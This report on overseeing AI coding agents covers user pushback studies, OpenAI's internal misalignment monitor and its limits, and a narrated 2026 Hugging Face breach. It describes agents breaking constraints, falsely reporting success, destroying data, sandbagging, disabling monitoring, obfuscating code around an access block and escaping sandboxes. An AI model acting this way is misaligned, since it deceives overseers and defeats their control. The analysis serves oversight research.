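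Results from Anthropic's staff look more reassuring. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But better models could explain both changes. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could miss a silent defect as easily as a person could.

In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user saved to the project. Users objected to the agent's work about as often in these sessions as in others. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines of this code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents both contributed and 0.12 where people wrote everything.

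The comparison is flawed because a single scanner rule, about settings for automated project tasks, produced a third of all the warnings, and because people may give agents different kinds of projects from the ones they write themselves. Still, the combined results fit a reading between the other two, in which people keep looking but react mostly to faults they can see, such as a misplaced button, and less to faults that are usually harder to notice, such as an unsafe file path. People objected after 74% of prompts when the work involved the visible parts of websites and apps, compared with an average of about 46%.

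### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also start the exchange by asking a question, which helps even a user who isn't watching. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches. It stopped to get diagnostic information or test results in 21% and to clarify a vague request in 13%.

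Baumann and colleagues found the opposite order in their Claude Code sessions, where the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 4.5%. They were surprised that their rate of clarification questions was so much lower than Anthropic's.

Different definitions may explain part of the gap between the two studies. One study's example of a question uses a special tool that shows the user a list of options, so a question at the end of an ordinary reply might not count. Anthropic had Claude label why the agent stopped, and its categories include requests for passwords and test results. The studies also had different users. It is unclear whether agents or people stop the work more often until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs.

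The timing of an agent's questions also matters more than their number. Asking about the colour of a button is of little use if the agent then deletes a database without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Agreeing on a plan first

People seem more likely to intervene when an agent presents a plan. Baumann and colleagues found that handing over a finished plan was the agent's last action before 14.7% of interruptions, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. Claude Code users also reject plans at a high rate.

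Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI builds on this habit. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work:

1. The employee types the request. If it is unclear, the system asks a question. It then lists the steps it intends to take.
2. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point in the list. Nothing runs until the employee accepts the plan.
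3. While the agent operates a web browser, the employee can pause it, type an instruction, or click in the same browser to choose another seat. The agent hands over control as soon as the employee does this and continues when told to.
4. If the plan stops working, the system proposes a new one for approval. It also asks before actions that may be impossible to undo. The developers mark some types of action, such as uploading a file, as always needing approval and others, such as scrolling, as never needing it. An AI model judges the uncertain ones, such as clicking a button.
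5. At the end, the employee can go through the agent's actions or ask follow-up questions to check the booking.

The system asks the user for help only after its other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this rule by trying the system out, because they had no data on the right times to ask to tune it with.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Magentic-UI completed 72.2% of WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on real websites. On two other benchmarks it matched Magentic-One, the more autonomous system the team adapted it from, which suggests that the steering controls did not make the agent less capable. The researchers ran these tests without a user, so the scores don't measure how much steering helps.

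*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, an interface that pauses to show an agent's steps and lets the user change a single one. Users needed 13 words on average to correct one step, compared with 27.6 to write a new prompt for the whole task, because a new prompt had to repeat the context. Participants also reported feeling more in control. Shorter corrections should encourage people to make more of them, but a feeling of control is only perceived oversight and is little evidence of how well people catch faults.

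In early research for *Plover* (2026), an interface for agents that operate graphical programs, participants struggled to track changes to the plan while the agent worked and to understand how their interventions affected that work. Plover therefore labels each plan as draft, proposed or locked, and shows a history of revisions.

An interruption is also useless if the agent doesn't change course. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a way to test this on web tasks. The researchers record a complete run, replay it up to a chosen fraction of its length, insert a new message from the user and let the agent continue. Using a fraction of the run rather than a fixed step makes short and long tasks comparable. In this test the user always speaks up at the chosen moment, but a real user may not.

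### Detecting misalignment from complaints

Tang and colleagues conducted the largest study of what goes wrong in such sessions, collecting 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects. An early version of Baumann and colleagues' collection supplied 5,785 of the sessions, and the rest came from chat histories that developers had exported with another tool. Some developers used an agent in a code editor, and others gave an agent commands in a terminal.

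There were too many sessions to read by hand, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 search each one for pushback, meaning a message in which the user tells the agent that what it did was wrong or unwanted. The model read whole sessions because a complaint may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. It found 29,896 candidate episodes, and for each one it wrote a description and copied the supporting messages.

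Many of the model's claims were unfounded. Sometimes it flagged behaviour that had not bothered the developer. It also reported skipped tasks that the agent could have done outside the logged conversation. The researchers therefore had the model check each record again, this time only for whether the quotations supported the claim. This second check kept 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%.

Two experts then examined 200 of the remaining records. They found every quotation in the original session and judged that 93% of the records described genuine misalignment (95% confidence interval: 89% to 96%). The researchers also ran the second pass without its list of common errors, which made it keep more records. They inspected 30 of the additional records, and 27 were false. The strictness of the second pass therefore seems justified. If a company used only the first pass, roughly half of its reports would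 be wrong.

Tang and colleagues' method gives a much lower rate of trouble than simply counting objections. They found about 0.05 episodes of trouble per user message in terminal sessions and 0.13 in editor sessions. Baumann and colleagues, who counted objections, found pushback after about 46% of prompts in Claude Code sessions, and pushback or an interruption in 50.2%.

The first count is broader because it includes developers who changed their minds and counts each message about the same fault separately. It also relies on a small AI model to identify pushback, and that model agreed with human labels in only 79 of 100 test cases. Tang and colleagues combined related messages into one episode and dropped doubtful ones. Half of all turns is therefore too high an estimate of how often agents make mistakes that users notice, and one in twenty may be too low.

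### What developers complained about

An episode could have more than one form, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Form of misalignment | Example | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | Marks tasks as done without the approval the developer required | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Takes a question about a slide's layout as a request to change it | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
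| Inaccurate self-report | Calls a feature complete when it fails on first use | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | Adds a test that expects the wrong year | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Blames old settings for errors in current files | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Adds infrastructure that nobody requested | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Malformed command | Uses syntax that the developer's system rejects | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

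Broken constraints are the most common form of misalignment and the one that better instructions are least likely to fix. In about three-quarters of these episodes, Tang and colleagues attribute the fault to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction. Some agents kept breaking the constraint after repeated complaints.

Inaccurate self-reports especially matter for oversight because people use an agent's report to decide whether to check further. In one session, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that its work was finished and functioning. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database lacked the column for it. If the developer had accepted the report without testing, the session would have looked like a success.

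How often agents inaccurately report success depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions. Transluce, a research organisation cited by Baumann and colleagues, found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions in the *SWE-chat* collection. Tang and colleagues count any claim of success that the developer's next messages contradicted, including premature claims about untested work. Transluce may have used a narrower definition.

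### One fault from instruction to fix

A short episode in Tang and colleagues' study includes every stage. A developer asked an agent, in Japanese, to deploy the latest code to production, the live system that customers use. The agent's first command line used "&&" to join two commands, one to move to the project folder and one to check the state of the code. Many command shells accept "&&", but the developer's version of PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, does not, so the line failed.

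The developer replied with the error message, which showed that "&&" was not valid in this version. The agent acknowledged the problem and said it would run the commands separately. The log records the cause as a default habit that did not suit the developer's system, the only consequence as extra effort, and the episode as resolved after the developer pushed back.

Oversight was easy in this case because the shell detected the fault before anything had changed, and the problem needed no diagnosis. By contrast, the developer whose agent claimed to have completed ten tasks discovered the fault only when using the feature.

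The fix was also incomplete, because nothing in the exchange would stop the agent from using "&&" again the next day. Tang and colleagues compared consecutive sessions from the same project. Misalignment appeared in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with misalignment, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without it. When both sessions had misalignment, a malformed command was about four times as likely as usual in the second session if there was one in the first. These figures don't prove that the same faults carried over, because some projects are harder than others or have developers who complain more. But if a fault does return, a line in the project's standing instructions might prevent it more reliably than another complaint.

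### What the faults cost and who repaired them

In 90.5% of episodes, the only visible harm was the developer's extra effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% involved easily reversible damage to the code or another part of the system, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse.

One of the 11 began when a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the configuration of the service that held the user accounts, which replaced the account store and destroyed existing data. Its next plan would have deleted the accounts again. The developer restored what they could by hand and told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery. Five episodes in this group affected systems outside the project, where reverting the code doesn't restore what was lost.

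The number 11 is uncertain because the AI model's labels for severity of damage matched the experts' in only 64% of test cases, its worst result. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. That supports the claim that such damage is rare, but 2% of all the episodes would be about 320. Tang and colleagues also warn against treating low damage as proof that the agents are safe, since developers often corrected a fault before it could spread.

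Few logs show how an episode ended. Only 9.3% contain a visible resolution:

| How the fault was resolved | Episodes | Share of visible resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed it after pushback | 1,376 | 91.5% |
| The developer took over | 83 | 5.5% |
| The agent corrected itself | 45 | 3.0% |

Developers report a failure because they want it fixed, but once it is, they usually go on to the next task without confirming the fix. The low resolution rate therefore doesn't mean that they left nine in ten faults unrepaired.

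The 3% is a poor measure of how well agents correct themselves, because the data exclude mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained. The result shows that when a developer did object, the objection nearly always came before the fix. Agents corrected themselves more often after malformed commands, in about a fifth of visible resolutions, probably because a failed command immediately returns an error message.

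Developers took over more often when an agent had done too much. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking undo is easier than explaining which changes to remove.

### Fewer complaints, but a different mixture

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of misalignment episodes per user message fell, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. A type of episode can become less frequent and still grow as a share of the total. For example, if broken constraints fell from 30 of 100 episodes per 1,000 messages to 24 of 60, their share would rise from 30% to 40%.

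Tang and colleagues suggest that training may have improved some behaviours more than others. AI developers can automatically test whether a program works and reward the model if it does. It is harder to check whether an agent kept a change small when asked to, or reported its work honestly. Training that rewards apparent completion might even encourage agents to claim success too early. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not examine how any of the agents had been trained.

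Terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per message than editor sessions, also became more common. The fitted trend drops by about 0.12 episodes per message over the period, but the average difference between the two session types is only 0.08. Even a complete switch from editor to terminal sessions would therefore explain at most two-thirds of the fall.

The rise in inaccurate self-reports is less well established than the rise in broken constraints, because it may partly reflect a changing mix of editor and terminal sessions. When the researchers analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share of inaccurate reports rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both.

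A fall in complaints could also mean that people check less, and the logs can't rule this out. A developer who no longer reads the code will stop complaining about faults in it but will still notice when an agent ignores a direct order. Complaints would then become rarer, and a larger share of them would be about broken constraints, even if the agents had not improved.

### Faults that leave no complaint

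A search for complaints may miss many faults. In the laboratory study of silent defects, participants never recognised the defect in 39 of 71 tasks, so such a search would have missed more than half of the defects. Tang and colleagues expect developers' manual fixes to hide minor coding faults more than broken constraints, so the method may overstate the lead that broken constraints have in the table.

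The experts who checked coverage gave the search an average score of 1.77 out of 2 for finding the episodes in 30 sessions. But they too looked only for misalignment that a developer had made visible, so the score does not measure how much other misalignment the search missed.

The code that users keep provides some evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. Baumann and colleagues compared every line the agents wrote with the version the user finally saved, and found that 59.4% of the lines survived. Users discarded most of the rest, about 30% of the total. In 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers examined, the code did not reappear in any form, so users had rarely just moved it.

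This measure includes silent corrections, but it doesn't distinguish bad lines from good drafts that the user no longer needed. An unnoticed fault also counts as a success, because the faulty line survives. Where agents wrote nearly all the code, 65% of their lines survived, but Baumann and colleagues caution that users may have looked less closely. The overall survival rate was 44.3% in an earlier release of the data, but the collection has grown from 205 projects to 707 and covers more kinds of agent, so the rise doesn't show that agents improved by that much.

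The collection misses some failures because it excludes sessions that developers gave up on without saving any of the code. An AI model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. If these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 59.

To find the remaining faults, a person or an automated monitor has to examine sessions in which nobody objected and judge what the developer would have minded. In 39% of the records that Tang and colleagues' second pass rejected, the model had criticised behaviour to which the developer had raised no visible objection. Some of those criticisms may have been right, but there is no way to tell which from the logs.

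## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI has an AI model check the sessions of the coding agents its own staff use, including sessions where nobody objected. The company described this system in March 2026. Tarre (2026) notes in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that these agents can reach some company systems, read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards and sometimes try to alter it.

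### What the monitor reads and whom it alerts

One of OpenAI's agents received an "Access is denied" error and tried a series of ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built the forbidden code in small pieces, so that no single step looked wrong. Eventually it switched to a method that respected the restriction. A reviewer who saw one step at a time might have passed them all, so OpenAI's monitor reads the whole session:

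1. When a session ends, the monitor receives the full record. This contains the messages from the user and the developer, the agent's replies, every tool it used and what the tool returned. It also contains the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. In March the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most capable model.
2. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. It assigns each case a category and a severity level.
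3. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it sends the more serious cases to people. Staff from OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams investigate them.

Unlike auto mode's classifier, OpenAI's monitor receives the agent's explanations and the contents of files. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to persuasion.

OpenAI's monitor checks actions after they run. If an agent damages something one minute into an hour-long session, the alert may arrive almost an hour and a half later, when people can only repair the damage. The person who receives the alert then needs time to read it. OpenAI hopes a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

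In the "Access is denied" case, OpenAI found that the wording of its standing instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest comes mainly from custom or local set-ups, which OpenAI says it is working to include. Human reviewers see only the sessions that the monitor flags. OpenAI argues that this limits how much of its employees' work other people read. It also means that an unflagged session will normally reach a reviewer only if an employee reports it.

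### About seven alerts a day

OpenAI ran the monitor on tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of these were tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in about 150 days, including the tests, is roughly seven a day. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor checked about 133,000 trajectories a day and raised one such alert for every 20,000. At five minutes each, the alerts would take just over half an hour a day to review. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the same traffic would produce more than 1,300 alerts a day, which would take about 111 hours to review.

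The false alarm rate at this level can't be higher than 0.005%, even if every alert was wrong. That is an impressive figure for the reviewers' workload. But a monitor can also keep its alerts low by missing things or grading them too leniently, and a count of alerts can't distinguish this from good behaviour. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 alerts were real misalignment outside the tests:

| Hypothetical catch rate | Misaligned trajectories | Share of 20 million | Missed |
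|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 444 | 1 in 45,000 | 44 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 40,000 | 1 in 500 | 39,600 |

All three rows would look the same to the people who receive the alerts. If the uncovered 0.1% of traffic also makes up 0.1% of sessions, it amounts to about 20,000 sessions in five months, or 20 for every alert.

Other OpenAI agents have misbehaved without anyone noticing quickly. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 18 June 2026 an agent looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents made some 15,000 edits to a German wiki, turning it into a message board for getting around restrictions,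 and that two outside researchers found the edits while searching the internet. The coding monitor may not have covered these agents, so neither case is evidence against it, but both show that a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that agents are behaving well.

### Checking the monitor against what employees noticed

OpenAI's main evidence for the monitor is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and others that might have gone unnoticed. Critics replied that matching employee reports is a low standard, because nobody had designed those incidents to escape detection.

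The strength of this evidence depends first on how many cases employees reported. If they had reported ten and the monitor had missed none, its true miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 100 reports and no misses, the limit would be 3%.

The kind of case matters more, because employees report what they notice, and a monitor probably catches the same conspicuous behaviour easily. Anthropic's permission experiment gives a rough estimate of the resulting error. Auto mode blocked 96% of the dangerous commands that testers had refused, but only 89% of all dangerous commands. A company that checked auto mode only against the testers' refusals would have estimated auto mode's miss rate at 4% instead of 11%. The gap could be much wider for silent defects or for an agent that hides what it is doing.

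OpenAI also tested the monitor on an agent instructed to sabotage code changes, and the monitor scored perfectly. Tarre reports that OpenAI cautioned that this test was easier than real work in several ways. The company acknowledges that it can't yet measure the monitor's miss rate on ordinary traffic with confidence.

Deliberate tests in live traffic would come closest to measuring the monitor's catch rate. If OpenAI's staff staged 600 incidents and the monitor flagged 540, its catch rate for incidents of that kind would be 90%. Such tests work only if the monitor can't distinguish staged incidents from real ones and the staff can think of what a misaligned agent would do.

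Another way to test monitoring is to replay a known failure. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran an expanded version of its monitoring on the recorded activity from the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. Catching a known incident is a useful minimum requirement, but engineers can easily build a system to do so when they know how the incident unfolded. A fairer test would use incidents they had never seen.

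An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system said in March that other laboratories appeared to be behind OpenAI in the resources, coverage and capability of their monitoring. Published figures can't confirm or refute this, because Anthropic's 89% is the share of planted commands that were caught, while OpenAI's 1,000 alerts are a count from daily work, where the catch rate is unknown.

### The newest model as its own watchman

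A second objection was to using GPT-5.4 Thinking as the monitor. If the newest model ever began to scheme, the copy acting as monitor might cover for the copy it was watching. OpenAI replied that collusion is a real concern that it needs to measure, but that its most powerful models make the best monitors for now. It also said that different monitors, including older models, read every trajectory. The misalignment it mostly sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to, which doesn't require loyalty between models.

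The answer is reasonable for the faults OpenAI has found. An older model adds a different view, although it may be too weak to follow what a newer one is doing. But two OpenAI models with similar training may miss the same faults without colluding, just as models from one developer tend to choose the same wrong answers in multiple-choice tests.

A later test illustrates this worry. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a security simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

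OpenAI's technical document gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the exact figures deserve caution. One possible explanation is that the agent's reasoning made a violation sound acceptable. The institute warned about correlated failures between models of the same family. It could not freely compare the result with results from other companies' models, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

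If the result holds up, the simplest response is to run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the whole record, and escalate a case when either flags it. On those records, the two together would have missed at most 19%, though they would raise more false alarms.

### Why the reasoning text usually helps

Exame mentions other experiments in which a monitor that read the chain of thought caught problems that were invisible in the actions. The "Access is denied" case shows why. Each small piece of code may have an innocent purpose, but a sentence in the chain of thought about avoiding the restriction shows how the pieces are connected.

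*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures monitorability. It calls a model's behaviour monitorable if a monitor can predict some property of it, such as whether the model is cheating, from the material available. That material has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it, but it doesn't have to include all of the model's thinking. For example, a model that multiplies two long numbers can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, because a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

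Their score, called g-mean², multiplies the catch rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes:

g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. The measure doesn't account for how rare harm is, so a high score doesn't guarantee a manageable workload. The first monitor in the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents would score 0.89, although hardly any of its flags were correct.

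Some of the tests compare a model's behaviour with and without a change to the task. In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, the change steers the model towards a particular wrong answer. The researchers run each version 30 times and calculate the effect of the change:

effect = p₁ − p₀

p₁ is the rate of the behaviour with the change, and p₀ is the rate without it. The monitor then has to detect the behaviour that the change caused.

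This method once produced a false warning during a training run. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, and most of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, but the sandbagging score appeared to fall as though the model had learned to hide its reasons. By chance, a model might give a wrong answer in 10 of 30 runs without the change and 13 of 30 with it, and its reasoning would then contain no plan for a monitor to find.

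Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the change had a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate it. They report no score if fewer than 10% of the problems show an effect. OpenAI made this correction in April 2026, months before it reported that its newest model was harder to monitor than earlier ones, so the same error is unlikely to explain the difference.

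### How the reasoning became harder to monitor

Many researchers expected the chain of thought to lose some of its value. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. OpenAI says it tries to avoid strong pressure of this kind.

Reasoning can also become shorter for ordinary engineering reasons. Inc. Russia reports an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The study attributes this partly to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, so a company that serves millions of requests has a financial reason to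 choose the larger, less transparent model.

According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models' design so that they can think longer before producing each piece of reasoning text. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about keeping its models' reasoning legible. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, but the researchers dispute its account.

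Another risk is that a model deliberately controls what it writes in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which a model must, for example, answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word, noted its mistake and then used the word four more times.

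OpenAI relied on this weakness in March when it answered the criticism about employee reports. An attack designed to evade the monitor would have to come from the agent itself, the argument went, and an agent that can't control its reasoning would give itself away while planning. Six months later the premise had changed:

| Model | Followed instructions to alter its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
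| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures, from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, are for reasoning 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text) long. The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable because it came from much longer reasoning, which is harder for models to control.

A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that control to deceive, and in some of the tests that Inc. Russia describes, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, reported a decline in monitorability. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

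OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It therefore suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That reassurance will weaken if models come to need less written reasoning for the same work. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, even at the highest reasoning settings, which leaves a monitor with only the actions to check.

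OpenAI argues that Astra's better behaviour makes up for some of the loss. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer flags, even if it misbehaved just as often. If each model misbehaved in 540 tasks (1% of 54,000), a monitor that caught 80% of Sol's cases and 40% of Astra's would raise 432 flags for Sol and 216 for Astra.

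In the company's other evaluations, Astra also respected restrictions better, which makes real improvement more plausible. But these evaluations have a different weakness, because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. Transformer quotes Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, as concluding that low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised tests.

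In November, OpenAI published figures on how often its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Exame reports that six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. The range was 4.6% to 23.5% in the sessions of real coding work that OpenAI analysed. This is a good reason to monitor daily work as well as run tests, since an agent that thinks its work is real has less reason to behave better than usual. The true rates may be higher, because a model can suspect an evaluation without writing it down.

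The critical commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* accuses OpenAI of playing down how much monitoring ability it has lost. The company treats the loss as serious, and in October it reported adding other sources of evidence. According to Business Today, the first layer of the expanded system looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether to alert a person. This should help when the reasoning is missing, but the question of how much misbehavior the monitoring catches applies to the new layers too.

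Apollo, one of four organisations with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November, may provide independent answers. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's intentions during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

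The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further that month. He proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models may become until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

### When agents weaken the monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary engineering work had switched off safety alerts or removed monitoring from code they were editing. Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026) reports a clarification from the OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams that the agents had not disabled the monitoring of their own sessions. He had seen no model remove monitoring for openly misaligned reasons, but he was concerned that models were willing to weaken it.

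One explanation is that the agents were too eager to finish the job, which OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence. They may have treated the monitor like any other code in their way, without understanding why it was there. The more worrying explanation is that they tend specifically to evade monitoring for misalignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the company has no satisfying explanation yet and plans three kinds of test.

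The first uses paired evaluations. A pair might be two programming tasks that are identical except that a safety monitor gets in the way in one and an ordinary usage counter gets in the way in the other. If agents removed both equally often, over-persistence would be the better explanation, but removing the monitor more often would suggest that they were singling it out. OpenAI also plans to restart agents repeatedly from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and to examine their internal activity.

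OpenAI requires an automated reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and has specifically instructed it to block attempts to disable monitoring. (Cursor's check has almost the same name.) This block is necessary because the existing monitor reads sessions afterwards, so an agent could otherwise start unmonitored work before anyone received an alert. But Auto-Review still has to recognise the attempt, and since it is also a model, it might accept the agents' misreading of their instructions as reasonable.

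It matters where the monitoring runs. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* explains that Codex's own monitor runs in the service that handles requests to the model, where the agent can't reach it. Evaluation jobs are easier to start without monitoring because OpenAI doesn't require it for weaker models. In several other cases, agents launched new work with monitoring switched off, so only the original agent was still monitored.

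OpenAI intends to close this gap by requiring a safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work. Its systems would automatically stop any job not covered by one. Like a sandbox, this rule would work whether an agent was confused or evasive, provided the agent couldn't choose its job's category.

People disagree about whether repairs of this kind are enough. In July, after problems during internal use, OpenAI took an unreleased model offline and built new safeguards before continuing. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the decision but argued that catching one incident after another is no lasting solution if the models still circumvent restrictions whenever that helps them finish a task. On this view, the "Access is denied" case needed a change in the model's training, and better instructions only made the symptom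 less common.

### From an alert to a stopped run

A correct flag also has to lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the July breach. By October, only alerts at the highest severity level, P0, immediately paged OpenAI's security team. None of the October lapses that OpenAI described in detail reached P0, and nothing stopped those runs automatically.

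OpenAI now runs a similar monitor on customers' use of Astra whenever the model works with tools. Its guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a concern and that stopping the request doesn't undo the action. The customer has to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do and review any changes.

Stopping a run can take much longer than detecting a problem, as an incident on 20 September shows. An agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post. It reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, although the training environment was supposed to block such access. Mediafax reports that the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run stopped only after about two and a half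 hours.

The later investigation found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way. The monitor had graded some of these cases as less severe than OpenAI expected. Part of the problem was how alerts were interpreted: an agent's failure to get the information it requested was treated as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had already reached outside services. OpenAI has since revised its response procedures and added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same kind of access.

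## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face: detection, stopping and disclosure

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sealed test environment to contain them. People at OpenAI had seen the agents get around the environment's restrictions several times before the breach.

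### Timeline and delays

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplies software packages |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using these messages and reaching the internet without permission |
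| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents had gained administrator access to it |
| 7 July | Security tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
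| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC starts OpenAI's investigation, and responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

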